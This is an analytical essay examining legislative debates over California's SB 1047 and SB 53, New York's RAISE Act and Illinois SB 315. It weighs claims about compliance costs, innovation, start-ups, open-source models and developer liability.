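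Gounardes used "guardrails" only once in the speech, in a loose paraphrase of a *New York Times* article by Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic. He said Amodei had written that companies needed the government to make them adopt guardrails, a safety plan and a "pull-the-plug contingency plan". The article argued against a federal ban on state AI laws and for a national rule that developers disclose how they test their models and manage the risks. Gounardes also described the danger in stronger terms than his own press release did. He told the Senate that the technology "right now is fully capable of" creating chemical and biological weapons, whereas the release quoted OpenAI's narrower finding that its model could help experts plan to reproduce a known biological threat.

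Bennett compared AI models to guns when he answered the objection that California should regulate uses of AI and leave the underlying models alone. Murder is illegal, he said, but gun manufacturers still have some responsibility to make the gun safely and to see "that it's going to be used properly". The principle is reasonable, but guns are a very poor example. Since 2005 a federal law has shielded gun makers from most lawsuits over crimes committed with their products, and the federal product safety agency has no authority over firearms. A legislator who took the comparison seriously might conclude that AI developers should have very little responsibility for misuse. Medicines would have been a better example, except that drugs need government approval before sale, and the sponsors stressed that they were not asking for AI models to need it.

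### Making the companies keep their word

Both catchphrases rest on the same argument. The largest companies have already promised to test their models for catastrophic dangers, but promises can lapse, so the state should make this one binding. Since the companies intend to do the testing anyway, a legal requirement would add little burden.

Sixteen companies did sign a set of safety commitments at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, and at the June hearing Ari Kagan named Google, Meta and OpenAI among those that had pledged to do something similar to what the bill required. Wiener cited the Seoul commitments against critics who called the tests impossible while signing agreements there to carry them out. This is a strong reply to the complaint that nobody could comply, but weaker support for the claim that the bill merely repeated what companies had said.

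The Seoul signatories promised to assess their models' risks, set limits on the risk they would accept, and not release a model they could not keep within those limits. Each company set its own limits and decided whether it had met them. SB 1047 replaced the company's judgment with a legal standard, "unreasonable risk", that the attorney general could argue about in court. The bill also required companies to be able to shut their models down, and its final version required a yearly outside audit. Bennett's summary, that companies had to do their own due diligence and "that's all", left these duties out. A supporter could fairly say that the bill turned the promised tests into law, though it required more than those tests.

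The soundest part of the argument is that voluntary promises lapse. Wiener pointed out that nobody knew who would be running these companies in five years, or what profit pressure they would face. Bennett imagined a company explaining after a disaster that it had meant to do the review, but rushed at the last minute and planned to get to it two months after the launch. Kagan added that careful companies that keep their voluntary promises fall behind their competitors.

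Bores illustrated this last point with a hypothetical in a Transformer op-ed, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*. Company A tests its model thoroughly and loses market share to a quicker rival. In the next cycle it cuts its testing to three months, "Then two. Then one." Bores wrote that labs were already shortening their safety evaluations. A rule that binds every competitor is the standard solution to such a race, since no company then loses customers by being more careful than its rivals.

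The RAISE Act may not have been that rule. It set no minimum testing period, so Company A could still have cut its tests to a month, as long as the model it released did not pose an unreasonable risk. The claim in Gounardes's press release that the act "ensures no company is incentivized to cut corners" goes further than Bores's argument allows. The act would leave that incentive in place and counter it with the threat of a fine.

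### The price of a test and the price of a clerk

The sponsors had two figures to show that the demand was small, one from a neutral expert and one from an opponent.

The expert was METR's Chris Painter, who estimated that testing would cost from hundreds of thousands of dollars to "single-digit millions." For a $100 million training run, testing would add 0.3 percent to the cost at $300,000, 3 percent at $3 million, and 9 percent at $9 million, the top of his range. Because SB 1047 covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, these are close to the highest shares a developer would have paid. For a billion-dollar model, the shares would be a tenth as large if testing did not become more expensive as models grew.

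Painter said there were still many ways to run such tests, and that his figures were for getting early evidence that a model of the day lacked the dangerous abilities. But the law also attaches consequences to the result. If a model has those abilities, its developer must pay for a fix, or keep the model back and lose much of what it spent on training. Suppose, for illustration, that one $100 million model in twenty had to be shelved. The expected loss would be $5 million per model, as much as a fairly expensive round of tests. Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce had something like this in mind when she said that what looked like a simple assessment was really "a roundabout regulation of the technology itself".

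Bores cited the second figure during his 90 minutes of questions on the RAISE Act, repeatedly telling members that "an opposition memo" had estimated that compliance would take one full-time employee. Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank that favors free markets, wrote the memo, but at least one listener took the estimate for an admission by the AI companies.

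For his AEI memo, Rinehart asked the leading chatbots to read the act and estimate how many hours a frontier company would need to comply. Their estimates for the first year ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours, "effectively requiring a full-time employee". At about 2,080 hours per full-time year, that is between half a job and one and a third. Even at $200 an hour, the highest estimate comes to $562,000, a trivial sum for a company that has spent $100 million on computing.

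Rinehart was arguing that legislators play down compliance costs, and he warned that the real cost might be "much higher". Bores left out that warning when he gave the Assembly the estimate. An opponent's estimate is usually worth more than a supporter's, because opponents have no reason to understate a burden, but this one was a guess by the AI industry's own chatbots. Rinehart considered ordinary estimates of compliance costs "notoriously unreliable", so in an earlier piece for AEI he had told ChatGPT, Claude and Grok to act as compliance officers. The figure is believable for paperwork, but it can hardly include testing, since the upper part of Painter's range would pay for many employees.

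In Illinois, Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of start-ups and small AI companies, called SB 315's audits an "expensive requirement" that would send his members' capital to lawyers and lobbyists. Schweikert's report includes no cost figure from him, and the audit requirement applies to companies with revenues above $500 million.

### Light compared with what

When members pressed him, Wiener defended "light touch" by listing what he had left out. He told Joe Patterson, the committee's Republican vice chair, that people in the AI world had urged him to require a government license for building models this powerful, "and I politely said no". He had also rejected strict liability, which would have made a developer pay for harm even if it had acted reasonably. And he had refused to let private citizens sue under the bill, leaving that to the attorney general, though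 he conceded that ordinary lawsuits under existing law would continue.

The list is accurate, and it shows that SB 1047 was a compromise. But it does little to show that the bill was "light", since almost any bill is lighter than some other bill its author could have written. Kagan mentioned at the same hearing that opponents were asking for "a lighter touch bill", so they were comparing SB 1047 with a weaker bill while its defenders compared it with a stronger one.

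Patterson was friendly but unconvinced. "Nobody else has described it to me quite that way," he told Wiener. The day before, he had seen people outside his office trying to work out what the latest amendments did, and he wanted to hear from the companies before deciding. His remark is good evidence that the phrase had not caught on outside Wiener's camp, but weak evidence about the bill itself, because people who come to a legislator's office about a bill are usually those it would burden.

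Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the committee and wanted the bill to advance, also resisted the phrase, telling Wiener she was not sure she would call the bill "light touch" and suggesting "reasonable" instead. Her word is better because it describes the burden relative to the danger, so even a demanding duty can be reasonable if the danger is great enough. "Light" describes only the burden, so an opponent can rebut it by finding one burdensome clause.

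She supported it by saying that many of the Chamber of Commerce's members already did risk assessments, and that the European Union's AI Act would require much more of them, including, as everyone believed, licenses for models this risky. She was wrong about the licenses. The European law requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, but developers don't need a license to release a model. That makes the law more like SB 1047 than she supposed. Daylami replied that she had heard California's bill went further than Europe's law in some respects, but that she had not had time to compare them.

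### A minor duty and a major harm

The small burden and large benefit that sponsors attribute to the law mostly occur in different situations. If companies are already running the required tests and would continue to, the law adds almost no burden but also prevents almost nothing. If a company would otherwise have skipped the tests, the law might prevent a disaster, but it is no longer light for that company, which must pay for tests it did not want, accept weeks of delay and perhaps give up a release.

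This weakens the slogan more than the case for the law. Suppose the law makes a company run $5 million of tests it would otherwise have skipped, and the harm at stake is $500 million, the minimum damage for a cyberattack to count as a critical harm under SB 1047. The tests pay for themselves if they cut the chance of that harm by one percentage point. For a pandemic that cost a trillion dollars, a cut of five in a million would be enough. A duty can therefore be well worth imposing even when it is a burden, provided the tests can detect the danger and the developer has to act on the results.

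SB 1047 and the RAISE Act as passed both prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. This was their strongest requirement, and the laws now in force lack it. LawAI, a research institute for AI law, says SB 53 and the RAISE Act now impose "transparency and incident reporting requirements". A large developer must follow the plan it publishes, but under SB 53 it may change the plan if it also publishes its reasons. "Light touch" is a much fairer description of these requirements than of the bill Wiener and Bennett applied it to.

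The later laws also come closest to what Bores claimed the RAISE Act would do in his post on the night it passed, which was to make developers keep their promise. They hold developers to their promises almost literally, but each developer decides what to promise and can promise little. Jonathan Iwry, a fellow at the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, told Schweikert that it was important to remember "how modest many of these requirements still are" compared with the scale of the technology. He welcomed SB 315 but feared that standards meant as a first step could become permanent.

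SB 315's yearly audit adds a check on whether companies keep their word. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Illinois Senate, objected to the lack of limits on who could do the audit, rather than to the burden on companies. He said in committee on May 13, 2026 that he saw nothing in the text to "prohibit my next-door neighbor from being a third-party auditor". He was right to worry, because a rule light enough to allow unqualified auditors would allow audits that cost little and catch nothing.

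The following week, the sponsor, Mary Edly-Allen, accepted amendments that spelled out who may conduct an audit, what it must include and how the auditor must protect trade secrets. Senate Republicans contributed to them, as did Anthropic, the state's emergency management agency and Secure AI, a nonprofit that supports regulation. The Senate then passed the bill 52–5. Linero still objected that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards. Her objection has force if an auditor must decide whether a model is safe, which no existing profession is trained to do, but much less if the auditor only has to check whether the company followed its published plan.

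## Innovation, start-ups and jobs

Sponsors stressed that their bills were light-touch largely because opponents repeatedly told legislators that frontier AI bills would stifle innovation. At the June 2024 hearing on SB 1047, Jacqui Irwin said she had heard this "over and over again" and asked the opposition witnesses what would happen if California slowed development. According to the CalMatters transcript, a witness from a small San Diego weather-forecasting company expected to lose access to better models, while Ronak Daylami of the California Chamber of Commerce expected businesses to develop AI in "states next door that don't have these regulations".

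"Stifle innovation" can mean that the law will cover small firms, that investment will fall, that developers will leave the state, or that uses nobody has imagined yet will never appear. Wiener usually replied that the bill covered only the largest companies. This is a good answer to the concern about small firms, but it barely addresses the concern about unknown uses.

### Small firms, a spreadsheet and the thresholds

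Wiener told the June hearing that online claims that the bill would cover "tiny startups" were false and were scare tactics. On the Assembly floor, Steve Bennett said it applied only to companies that spent over $100 million on development. The weather forecaster, who testified against the bill, conceded that "our AI model would not be covered by this bill in all honesty".

In New York, Brian Maher, a Republican from the Hudson Valley, asked Bores whether the bill would punish someone for using an Excel spreadsheet to put a list of 500 companies in alphabetical order. The sorting, he said, might disadvantage people whose surnames come late in the alphabet, and those people might mostly belong to one ethnic group. Bores said it would not, because the bill gave private citizens no new right to sue, Excel did not meet the bill's definition of artificial intelligence, a spreadsheet was nowhere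 near a frontier model, and the bill contained nothing about discrimination. Maher may have been thinking of another kind of AI law, such as Colorado's 2024 law on discrimination by automated systems, which does apply to ordinary businesses.

The thresholds were more complicated than the sponsors made them sound. SB 1047 covered a newly trained model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, more models meet the first condition without meeting the second. If the price halved every two years, a training run that cost $100 million in 2024 would cost $25 million in 2028, and a start-up that could afford it would still be exempt. Over time, the cost threshold would have exempted more small firms, but also more powerful models. The version of the RAISE Act that the New York State Senate published in March 2025 calculated the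 cost at average market prices for cloud computing, so a developer could not avoid the threshold by getting a discount from a cloud partner.

Daylami called SB 1047's thresholds "arbitrary" and objected that regulators could change them, which was partly true. According to the CalMatters digest, the final bill required a state agency to update the definition of a covered model by 2027 and every year after that. But the agency could change only the computation threshold, while the $100 million threshold stayed fixed apart from inflation. Daylami could have made a stronger case against a provision that Bennett left out. The final text also covered anyone who spent more than $10 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford, on fine-tuning (further training) a covered model, provided the fine-tuning used enough computation.

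SB 53 changed the threshold again. Its heavier duties start at $500 million in annual revenue, but Wiener told the committee in September 2025 that developers below that figure "will still have a more limited obligation" if they train a frontier model, according to CalMatters. SB 1047, the stricter bill, would not have covered a start-up with no revenue that spent $60 million training a model above 10^26 operations, but SB 53 does. Few such start-ups exist and their duties are light, but the claim that the law exempts start-ups is no longer quite true.

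Size thresholds also weaken safety, as the Republican Diane Dixon pointed out at that hearing. She said the "nefarious actors" might be under $500 million and so "under the radar". Wiener answered that he did not want to put the same obligations on start-ups as on Google, Meta or OpenAI, and that he was always "striking a balance". Newsom had raised a similar problem a year earlier, when he vetoed SB 1047. *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025), a note by the law firm Morgan Lewis, attributes the veto to concerns that the bill could stifle innovation. But Newsom also wrote in his veto message that a bill aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized ones might prove just as dangerous.

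The provision that best answers the start-up objection also helped the governor justify his veto. New York's amending bill, sponsored by Gounardes and Bores, declares that developers should take care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". Revenue is a poor measure of the scale of those risks. It shows what a company can afford to do about them, which is a fair but separate reason to ask more of Google than of a start-up.

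### Investment and the firms downstream

After the concession, the weather forecaster's main argument was that small companies customize the software big companies build rather than simply using it, so when government sets special rules for the most powerful models, "the effects trickle down". Laura Bennett, who spoke for the Chamber of Commerce at the Judiciary Committee hearing of July 2, 2024, described the same mechanism. According to the CalMatters transcript, she warned of AI start-ups "that lose the possibility of building on the latest, more capable AI models".

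The argument is that the law raises the cost and legal risk of making a frontier model, so developers make fewer of them or release them later. The firms that build on those models then have worse products to sell, and investors put less money into those firms. By this reasoning, exempting small firms from the law would not protect them, because the harm reaches them through their suppliers.

Wiener replied that developers had already promised to do the tests, so the bill would not prevent "anyone from innovating". If a developer would otherwise have skipped them, the effect on start-ups that use its models depends on the result. METR's Chris Painter had said testing would take weeks, and a start-up can keep using last year's model for that long. It would lose a model for good only if the developer could not reduce the risk of mass casualties to a reasonable level, and that risk would matter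 more than the start-up's loss.

The witness's example was weaker than the general argument. A forecast that helps the Nature Conservancy prevent forest fires could also tell an arsonist which day would be driest, and the witness feared being liable for the fire. But the final bill excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could reasonably get elsewhere, and weather forecasts are widely available. The witness added that the company might one day spend $100 million on training, but by then it would no longer be the small business the objection was about.

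None of the three opponents estimated how much investment would disappear. Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, registered its opposition at the July hearing but was not one of the main witnesses. Start-up founders spoke on both sides, including Ari Kagan, who testified for SB 1047.

Ion Stoica, a Berkeley computer scientist and co-founder of the data company Databricks, told the Judiciary Committee that the bill tried to make models safe by limiting their cost and computing power. He pointed out that safer cars and planes cost more to build than dangerous ones. The bill imposed duties above a threshold but did not cap cost or computing power. The threshold gave developers some reason to spend $95 million rather than $105 million, but this distortion would matter only to those near it, and the leading companies were planning to spend far more.

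### Leaving California

Al Muratsuchi told the Assembly in August 2024 that one of his main concerns was whether the bill would end up "driving out AI developers from the State of California". He had asked one of the bill's sponsoring organizations about this, but in the CalMatters transcript he does not tell his colleagues what answer he got. He says that California must lead because Congress has failed to act, which is a reason to accept the risk of losing developers but does not show how large that risk is.

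When Daylami raised the possibility of companies moving to neighboring states, Wiener called the point "a little bit of a red herring" because, as with California's privacy law, "it's not about where you develop it". The law's reach depended on whether a company did business in the state. A company that moved its laboratory to Nevada would still have to comply if it offered its models to Californians, so moving would gain it nothing under this law.

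This is a strong reply to Daylami, but companies could still withhold their models from California. The Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* quotes a letter to Newsom from Ro Khanna, Zoe Lofgren and six other Democrats in Congress, who warned that companies might incorporate elsewhere "or simply not release models in California". Incorporating elsewhere would not exempt them under Wiener's rule, because they could escape the law only by giving up their customers in the state.

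Wiener reminded the committee in 2025 that California was the fourth or fifth largest economy in the world, and few companies would give up a market that size to avoid a safety document. But a developer could still withhold a model. In July 2024 Meta said it would not release a forthcoming model in the European Union, citing unpredictable regulation there. Meta planned to give that model away, so withholding it cost little in lost sales. The threat to withhold a model is more believable from a developer of open-source models than from one that sells subscriptions.

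Stoica was worried about losing researchers rather than companies. He said that researchers in a fast-growing field do not want "arbitrary limitations" and go where they can do their best work. He predicted that more doctoral students from China would return there and that others would consider Saudi Arabia or the United Arab Emirates, with their "huge funding". The doing-business rule does not address this concern, because it binds companies and a researcher can take a job abroad. But Stoica also said in July 2024, when SB 1047 was not yet law, that "this is already happening", so the bill was not what was drawing those researchers away. The funding he mentioned is a likelier cause.

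SB 53's duties took effect in January 2026, providing the first test of the argument that regulation would drive AI companies out of California. OpenAI and Anthropic have kept their headquarters in San Francisco and have continued to release new models to Californians. Anthropic, whose lobbyist had registered support for SB 53 at the September 2025 hearing, published its compliance plan in December 2025, before the law required it. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking the law by releasing a coding model without safeguards that OpenAI's own published framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law, which had not prevented the model's release.

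This counts against the prediction that any state law would make developers leave. It is much weaker evidence about SB 1047, which would have banned some releases and required yearly audits. It also cannot rule out a modest effect. Investment in AI was heavy throughout 2026, and a small loss of investment or the departure of a few researchers would be very hard to detect.

### The uses nobody has thought of

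Joe Patterson, the Republican vice chair in 2024, introduced the subject with a joke about Al Gore creating the internet. He told Wiener that if California had regulated technology then as much as it does now, "maybe we wouldn't have the same technological advancements", but added that he knew this was not Wiener's intention.

Patterson's point is hard to answer because the loss he describes would be invisible. Nobody planned most of what people now do online, and if an early rule had prevented some of it, no one would know what they had missed. A sponsor can show that a bill exempts a given start-up, but not that it won't prevent future inventions. Wiener responded by listing the harsher measures he had rejected, which shows restraint but does not resolve Patterson's doubt.

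Wiener could have pointed out a flaw in the comparison with the internet. Most of the early internet's surprises came from people experimenting on top of the network, and heavy regulation would have burdened them. A frontier bill is closer to a safety rule for the companies that ran the cables, because it regulates the few companies that make the underlying models and places no requirements on the people who try out new uses.

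Unknown uses could still be lost. A developer that worries about biological weapons may train its model to refuse a wide range of questions about biology, including some that would have led to useful work. Wiener told the June hearing he was excited that an AI model had come up with new antibiotics, and an overcautious safeguard might block that kind of work. Patterson's objection is therefore stronger if it is about how precisely developers can separate dangerous help from useful help, which the bills leave to the developers.

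In September 2025 Dixon asked, "how do we know that we will not stifle innovation?" She called the question perhaps rhetorical, and nobody can know that about any law. Wiener said that safety and innovation were "not mutually exclusive", which is true but does not show that this bill served both. More usefully, he said that companies could redact trade secrets from what they published, and could report confidentially to the state on models they used internally but had not released. Those provisions deal with one way a disclosure law can discourage invention, which is by revealing a company's work to its rivals.

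In New York, Mary Beth Walsh, a Republican from Saratoga County, asked more concretely whether the RAISE Act would help or hinder AI development in the state. Bores answered, in substance, that it would help because it would save developers from themselves. This resembles Wiener's argument that a disaster would bring a crackdown. It has some force for the industry as a whole but is less convincing for New York, because developers in every state would benefit equally if the act prevented a disaster. Walsh could accept everything Bores said and still wonder what her own state's companies would gain.

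Other supporters denied that the bill would stop the growth of tech. Devon Mathis told the Assembly he was "frankly sick of hearing" that claim. "No, we're not," he said. Stoica noted that nobody regulated cars in 1900, and Wiener replied that a massive number of people had died by the time regulation came in the 1960s. Wiener had the stronger argument. The example shows that people can die while lawmakers wait, and Americans kept buying cars after the federal safety law of 1966, so there is little sign that the rules destroyed the industry. But the comparison doesn't establish whether AI in 2024 was at the stage of cars in 1900 or in 1960.

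### CalCompute

The sponsors denied that they would harm innovation and claimed to be promoting it. Their main evidence was CalCompute, the proposed public computing cluster. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis written for a hearing that April, already lists a public cloud computing cluster among the bill's main parts, so CalCompute was not a late concession to critics.

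At the June hearing, Wiener named support for "competition and innovation in AI" as the first purpose of SB 1047, ahead of safety, and called CalCompute "an equalizer". Rebecca Bauer-Kahan thought CalCompute might be one of the most amazing things the bill would do. On the floor, Bennett answered the charge that the bill favored big companies by saying that CalCompute would "actually help small startups". In September 2025, Teri Olle of Economic Security California Action told the committee that Stanford had about 300 of the specialized chips needed to develop large models, while Microsoft had 1.8 million. She added that New York's public cluster, Empire AI, already had more than 200 researchers working on problems such as climate models and cancer diagnosis.

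Olle's comparison makes her case look a little stronger than it is, because Microsoft rents computing to customers all over the world while Stanford serves one campus. But a gap of 6,000 to one is still large enough to show that universities and small firms cannot do this kind of work on their own equipment.

Speakers described much more than the bills would do. An earlier version of SB 1047 required the state's technology department to commission consultants to create the cluster. By the time Bennett spoke, the bill only set up a consortium to write a framework for one and report to the legislature by January 2026, and even that depended on funding in a later budget. SB 53 has the same structure, with a later deadline. When Olle said that it "would establish a publicly owned and operated compute cloud", she was describing what she hoped the framework would lead to.

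Even a working CalCompute would not answer the opponents. A state could adopt either the public computing cluster or the safety duties without the other. If the duties slow down Google, giving a laboratory in Fresno cheap computing does not undo that. The cluster did give the sponsors a popular provision. Bauer-Kahan called it "the one piece that we should all agree on", and Wiener said more than one college campus had already asked to host it.

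New York's sponsors made the same claim with less to support it. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025), a press release issued on behalf of Gounardes and Bores, promised that the RAISE Act would protect New Yorkers "while supporting innovation and economic growth". The act contains nothing like CalCompute, and New York had set up Empire AI separately, so the act can support innovation only by preventing disasters and keeping its requirements modest.

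### Two arguments about jobs

Opponents and supporters of a frontier bill can both appeal to concerns about jobs. Opponents can argue that the state will lose technology jobs if the bill passes, while supporters can argue that AI itself will put people out of work.

Nobody made either argument when the Assembly's privacy committee heard SB 1047 in June 2024, in the floor debate that August, or when the committee took up SB 53 in September 2025. Muratsuchi's worry about losing developers implies a loss of jobs, but he did not mention jobs. Two representatives of the SEIU, a large labor union, registered support for SB 1047 at different hearings. They may well have been thinking of displaced workers, but the rules did not let additional witnesses give reasons.

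The silence about jobs is surprising, because California legislators readily bring them up on other bills. Shortly before the debate on SB 1047, Matt Haney recommended a bill on construction contracts partly because it would promote "high quality jobs". The day after the committee hearing on SB 53, Jeff Gonzalez, a Republican, opposed a bill on the electricity demands of data centers. According to the CalMatters transcript, he told the Assembly that his district had "a 20% unemployment rate" and was depending on data centers coming in. Gregg Hart, who presented the bill, answered that it only called for a study, and the bill passed.

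Gonzalez's speech suggests why opponents of the frontier bills did not argue the same way. A data center is in a particular district, and the legislator who represents that district can point to the people who would work there. The frontier bills covered a handful of companies, most of them in or near San Francisco, that employed few people relative to their value. A claim about lost jobs would also have depended on the claims about relocation and investment, so it would have had the same gaps.

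Supporters had their own reasons not to raise job displacement. The bills define catastrophe by deaths, injuries and damage, which excludes mass unemployment. The Los Angeles Times counted roughly 50 AI bills before the California legislature in 2024, some of them about jobs, so members who cared about displacement could raise it elsewhere. Wiener was also praising AI's potential and promising start-ups cheap computing, so it would have been awkward for him to warn that their products would take people's jobs.

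The argument about job displacement would not have helped him much anyway, because a developer could comply with every duty in SB 53 and still sell a model that replaced half the bookkeepers in the state.

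## Open source, liability and "regulating math"

Many start-ups build on open-source models that larger companies release for free, and opponents of SB 1047 argued that the bill would end these releases. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can monitor how customers use it, cut off a customer, or withdraw the model. A company that publishes the weights can't do any of this, because it doesn't know who has copies and can't delete them.

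Two parts of SB 1047 made that difference matter: the duty to be able to shut a model down, and downstream liability, a developer's legal responsibility for what other people do with its model. Under the version that the Senate Judiciary Committee (2024) analyzed in April, a developer that could not rule out a dangerous capability had to build in a "kill switch" before training. The wording could be read to cover copies on other people's computers. A capability also counted as hazardous even if it would appear only after outside experts had modified the model. The attorney general could ask a court to order the deletion of a model and its weights, and to impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the development cost, or 30 percent for a later violation.

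### The objection in four steps

The state Chamber of Commerce set out the objection in a letter to legislators that April. CalChamber (2024) argued that the bill would punish developers who did not "foresee and block any conceivably harmful use" that other people made of a model. Fortune (2024) reported the same fear among critics such as the computer scientists Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun. The full argument runs as follows:

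1. Once the weights are public, anyone can copy and modify them, and the developer cannot call them back.
2. Some people will modify or use the model to do harm, and the developer can neither foresee nor stop it.
3. The bill makes the developer answer for that harm.
4. A developer that must answer for things it cannot control will keep its weights private.

Therefore the bill will deter the release of open models, including harmless ones.

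The first premise is true, but only one of the two claims in the second is well supported. A developer cannot stop a stranger from retraining a downloaded model, but it can foresee much of what retraining could do by trying it before release. Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They concluded that even this version fell short of the company's threshold for high risk. Such a test can cover only techniques the testers know about, so it reduces the uncertainty but doesn't remove it.

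In June 2024 the best evidence for the second premise came from the legislature's own staff. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) explained that the original developer stayed responsible for a modified model until someone else had fine-tuned it with 3 × 10^25 operations, nearly a third of the computation needed to train the smallest covered model. The staff doubted that a developer could guarantee safety over such a range: "It is not clear that this is possible." They cited leaked figures suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), but warned that the figures might be unreliable. According to OpenAI, fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens was enough to start changing a model's behavior. If computation rises in proportion to the amount of text, a third party could do roughly 20 million times that much fine-tuning before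 responsibility passed to them.

The final bill protected the original developer from responsibility for other people's fine-tuning only if it passed a $10 million threshold. The developer could still be responsible if someone cheaply trained the model to stop refusing dangerous requests, which is the modification a developer has most reason to fear.

The third premise overstates what the bill did. "Any conceivably harmful use" would include fraud and harassment, while the bill was about critical harms and unreasonable risks. The fourth premise is plausible, but it counts against the bill only if the model is safe, because the bill was meant to deter the release of models that would create an unreasonable risk of mass casualties. The objection is therefore strongest for a developer whose model is probably harmless but who cannot prove it.

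Ng thought that deterring the release of open models would itself be dangerous. In *Pelosi Blasts California AI Bill Heading to Newsom's Desk as 'Ill-Informed'*, he told the San Francisco broadcaster KQED that fewer open models would "hamper researchers' ability to study cutting-edge AI and spot problems". The committee's staff agreed in part, noting that independent experts cannot examine the inner workings of closed models. This was a good argument about the open models of 2024. Meta trained the largest well-known one, Llama 3.1, with about 3.8 × 10^25 operations, below the bill's threshold. The same reasoning is a poor case for publishing a model that can help someone make a weapon, because researchers who find the problem after release cannot recall the copies.

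### Who holds the off switch

At the June 18, 2024, hearing, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan said open-source developers had asked how they could control a model "once it's out of our hands". She said the committee's amendment would therefore limit the shutdown duty to models a developer controlled. According to CalMatters, she also said that open-source models carried serious risks and were important for competition.

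The amended text supports her. It limited the shutdown duty to copies and derivatives "controlled by a developer", and it defined even an unmodified copy as a derivative, so the duty did not cover a downloaded copy. The committee's staff wrote that downloaded models would not contain "an immutable kill switch".

Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, repeated the complaint after the amendment, in an August 7 letter to Wiener (House Science Committee Democrats, 2024). Four days later, in his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (2024), Wiener correctly replied that she had described the shutdown provision inaccurately, because developers were no longer responsible for being able to shut down a model once they had open-sourced it.

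But the amendment did not change the ban on release, which also covered the risk from a model's derivatives. Bauer-Kahan said that developers should test a model before it left their hands. That is a sensible time to require testing, since it is the developer's last chance to act. It also means that a developer of open models has to consider every later modification before release, while a company with a closed model can monitor it and correct problems afterward.

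The amendment was also awkward for safety, because it required an off switch for models that companies could already turn off and exempted the models that nobody could. The exemption made sense because a law should not demand the impossible, but it did not make a dangerous model any safer.

Ronak Daylami of the Chamber of Commerce objected instead that a developer might have to shut down "integrations of a model that are not dangerous", meaning other companies' products that run on it. The witness from the San Diego weather-forecasting company feared losing a model because "some people misuse it". Limiting the shutdown duty to models the developer controls does not address their concern, but it would give such a company a reason to prefer an open model, because its own copy would keep running.

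In the Assembly's floor debate that August, Steve Bennett overstated the amendment's effect. Responding to the claim that the bill would ban open-source models, he said it "does not relate to how your AI is used by somebody else", only to the period when the developer controlled the model, according to CalMatters. That was true of the shutdown duty, but the ban on release was largely about use by somebody else, since a model materially enables a weapons attack only if a person uses it for one.

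Devon Mathis, who also supported the bill, brought up open source for the opposite purpose. He said other technology was moving toward open source while AI companies wanted to "keep all their secrets". This was a fair criticism of several leading companies, but an odd one from a supporter of a bill that secretive companies could obey more easily than open ones.

### Suits that already exist

Wiener told Joe Patterson that the opposition "really boils down to the liability piece", but argued that developers were already exposed to liability. If he released a model of any size and someone did something terrible with it, he said, "I can get sued today", though he admitted that the law was "probably a little unsettled". Ordinary tort law, which covers compensation for injuries, has no $500 million threshold and does not reserve lawsuits for the attorney general. The Senate Judiciary Committee's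 analysis cites the underlying rule in California's Civil Code, which makes people responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care.

Patterson drew the natural inference: "So, your bill affirmatively stops other litigation." Wiener said it did not.

Wiener had established only that defeating SB 1047 would not free open-source developers from the fear of lawsuits. The bill's narrower liability would have benefited them if it had replaced tort law for these harms, but the bill added to tort law, so the narrowness only limited how much liability it added. The bill might even have helped private plaintiffs, since California courts can presume negligence when someone violates a safety law and causes the kind of injury the law was meant to prevent.

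Bennett argued the opposite on the floor, saying that a reasonable review before release "actually will decrease your potential liability". He and the opponents could both be right, because a careful developer would have a record to show a jury, while a careless one would have violated a statute as well as a general duty of care.

Wiener also described the new liability as narrower than it was. He said the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophic harm, and only if the developer had skipped its evaluation. But the analysis before the committee also listed an imminent threat to public safety as grounds for action. A developer would also still have broken the law if it ran its tests and then released an unreasonably dangerous model.

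In August he amended the bill to fit his description more closely. According to KQED's *California's Most Contested AI Bill Is Up for a Vote*, the attorney general could no longer sue over negligent safety practices before a catastrophe. This slightly overstated the change, because the final text still allowed a suit over an imminent risk to public safety. Ng and other critics still argued that the threat of a suit would be enough to stop large companies from sharing their software.

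### Linear algebra

Josh Hoover, a Republican member of the committee, asked the opposition witnesses in June what a better balance would look like. The weather forecaster answered that the bill limited "linear algebra that you teach in high school". The witness said that laws already existed against fraud, impersonation and attacks on computers, and that legislators should target the wrong uses of mathematics rather than the science itself.

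Calling an AI model math is accurate. Its weights are numbers arranged in large tables, and running it consists mostly of multiplying those tables together, which is linear algebra. Wiener agreed that "this is linear algebra and basic science," but said it was "on a scale" and was more than the algebra someone did for homework in eighth or ninth grade.

Multiplying two three-by-three tables by hand takes 45 additions and multiplications. The bill's threshold of 10^26 operations is about two million billion billion times that many. Wiener was right that so large a difference in quantity can produce a difference in kind. The witness's argument is also too broad, because it would make a nuclear reactor merely physics. Bauer-Kahan made a similar point when she joked that people had reached the moon before they got this far in AI.

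However, a model's scale shows only that it may be able to do new things, not that those things are dangerous. The committee's staff conceded that models trained with 10^26 operations "may end up being completely harmless", and that a model trained with a tenth as many might one day be capable of a critical harm. The threshold identified models worth testing, and the case for restricting any one of them had to rest on the test results.

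The phrase "regulating math" described some versions of the bill better than others. The April version barred a developer from starting to train a model if an unreasonable risk remained, which is close to a rule about who may do a calculation. By June, the committee's summary listed a ban on using or releasing a dangerous model but none on training one, although the developer still needed a safety protocol and a shutdown capability before training began. A state can regulate whether a company publishes a model's weights without regulating the math that produced them.

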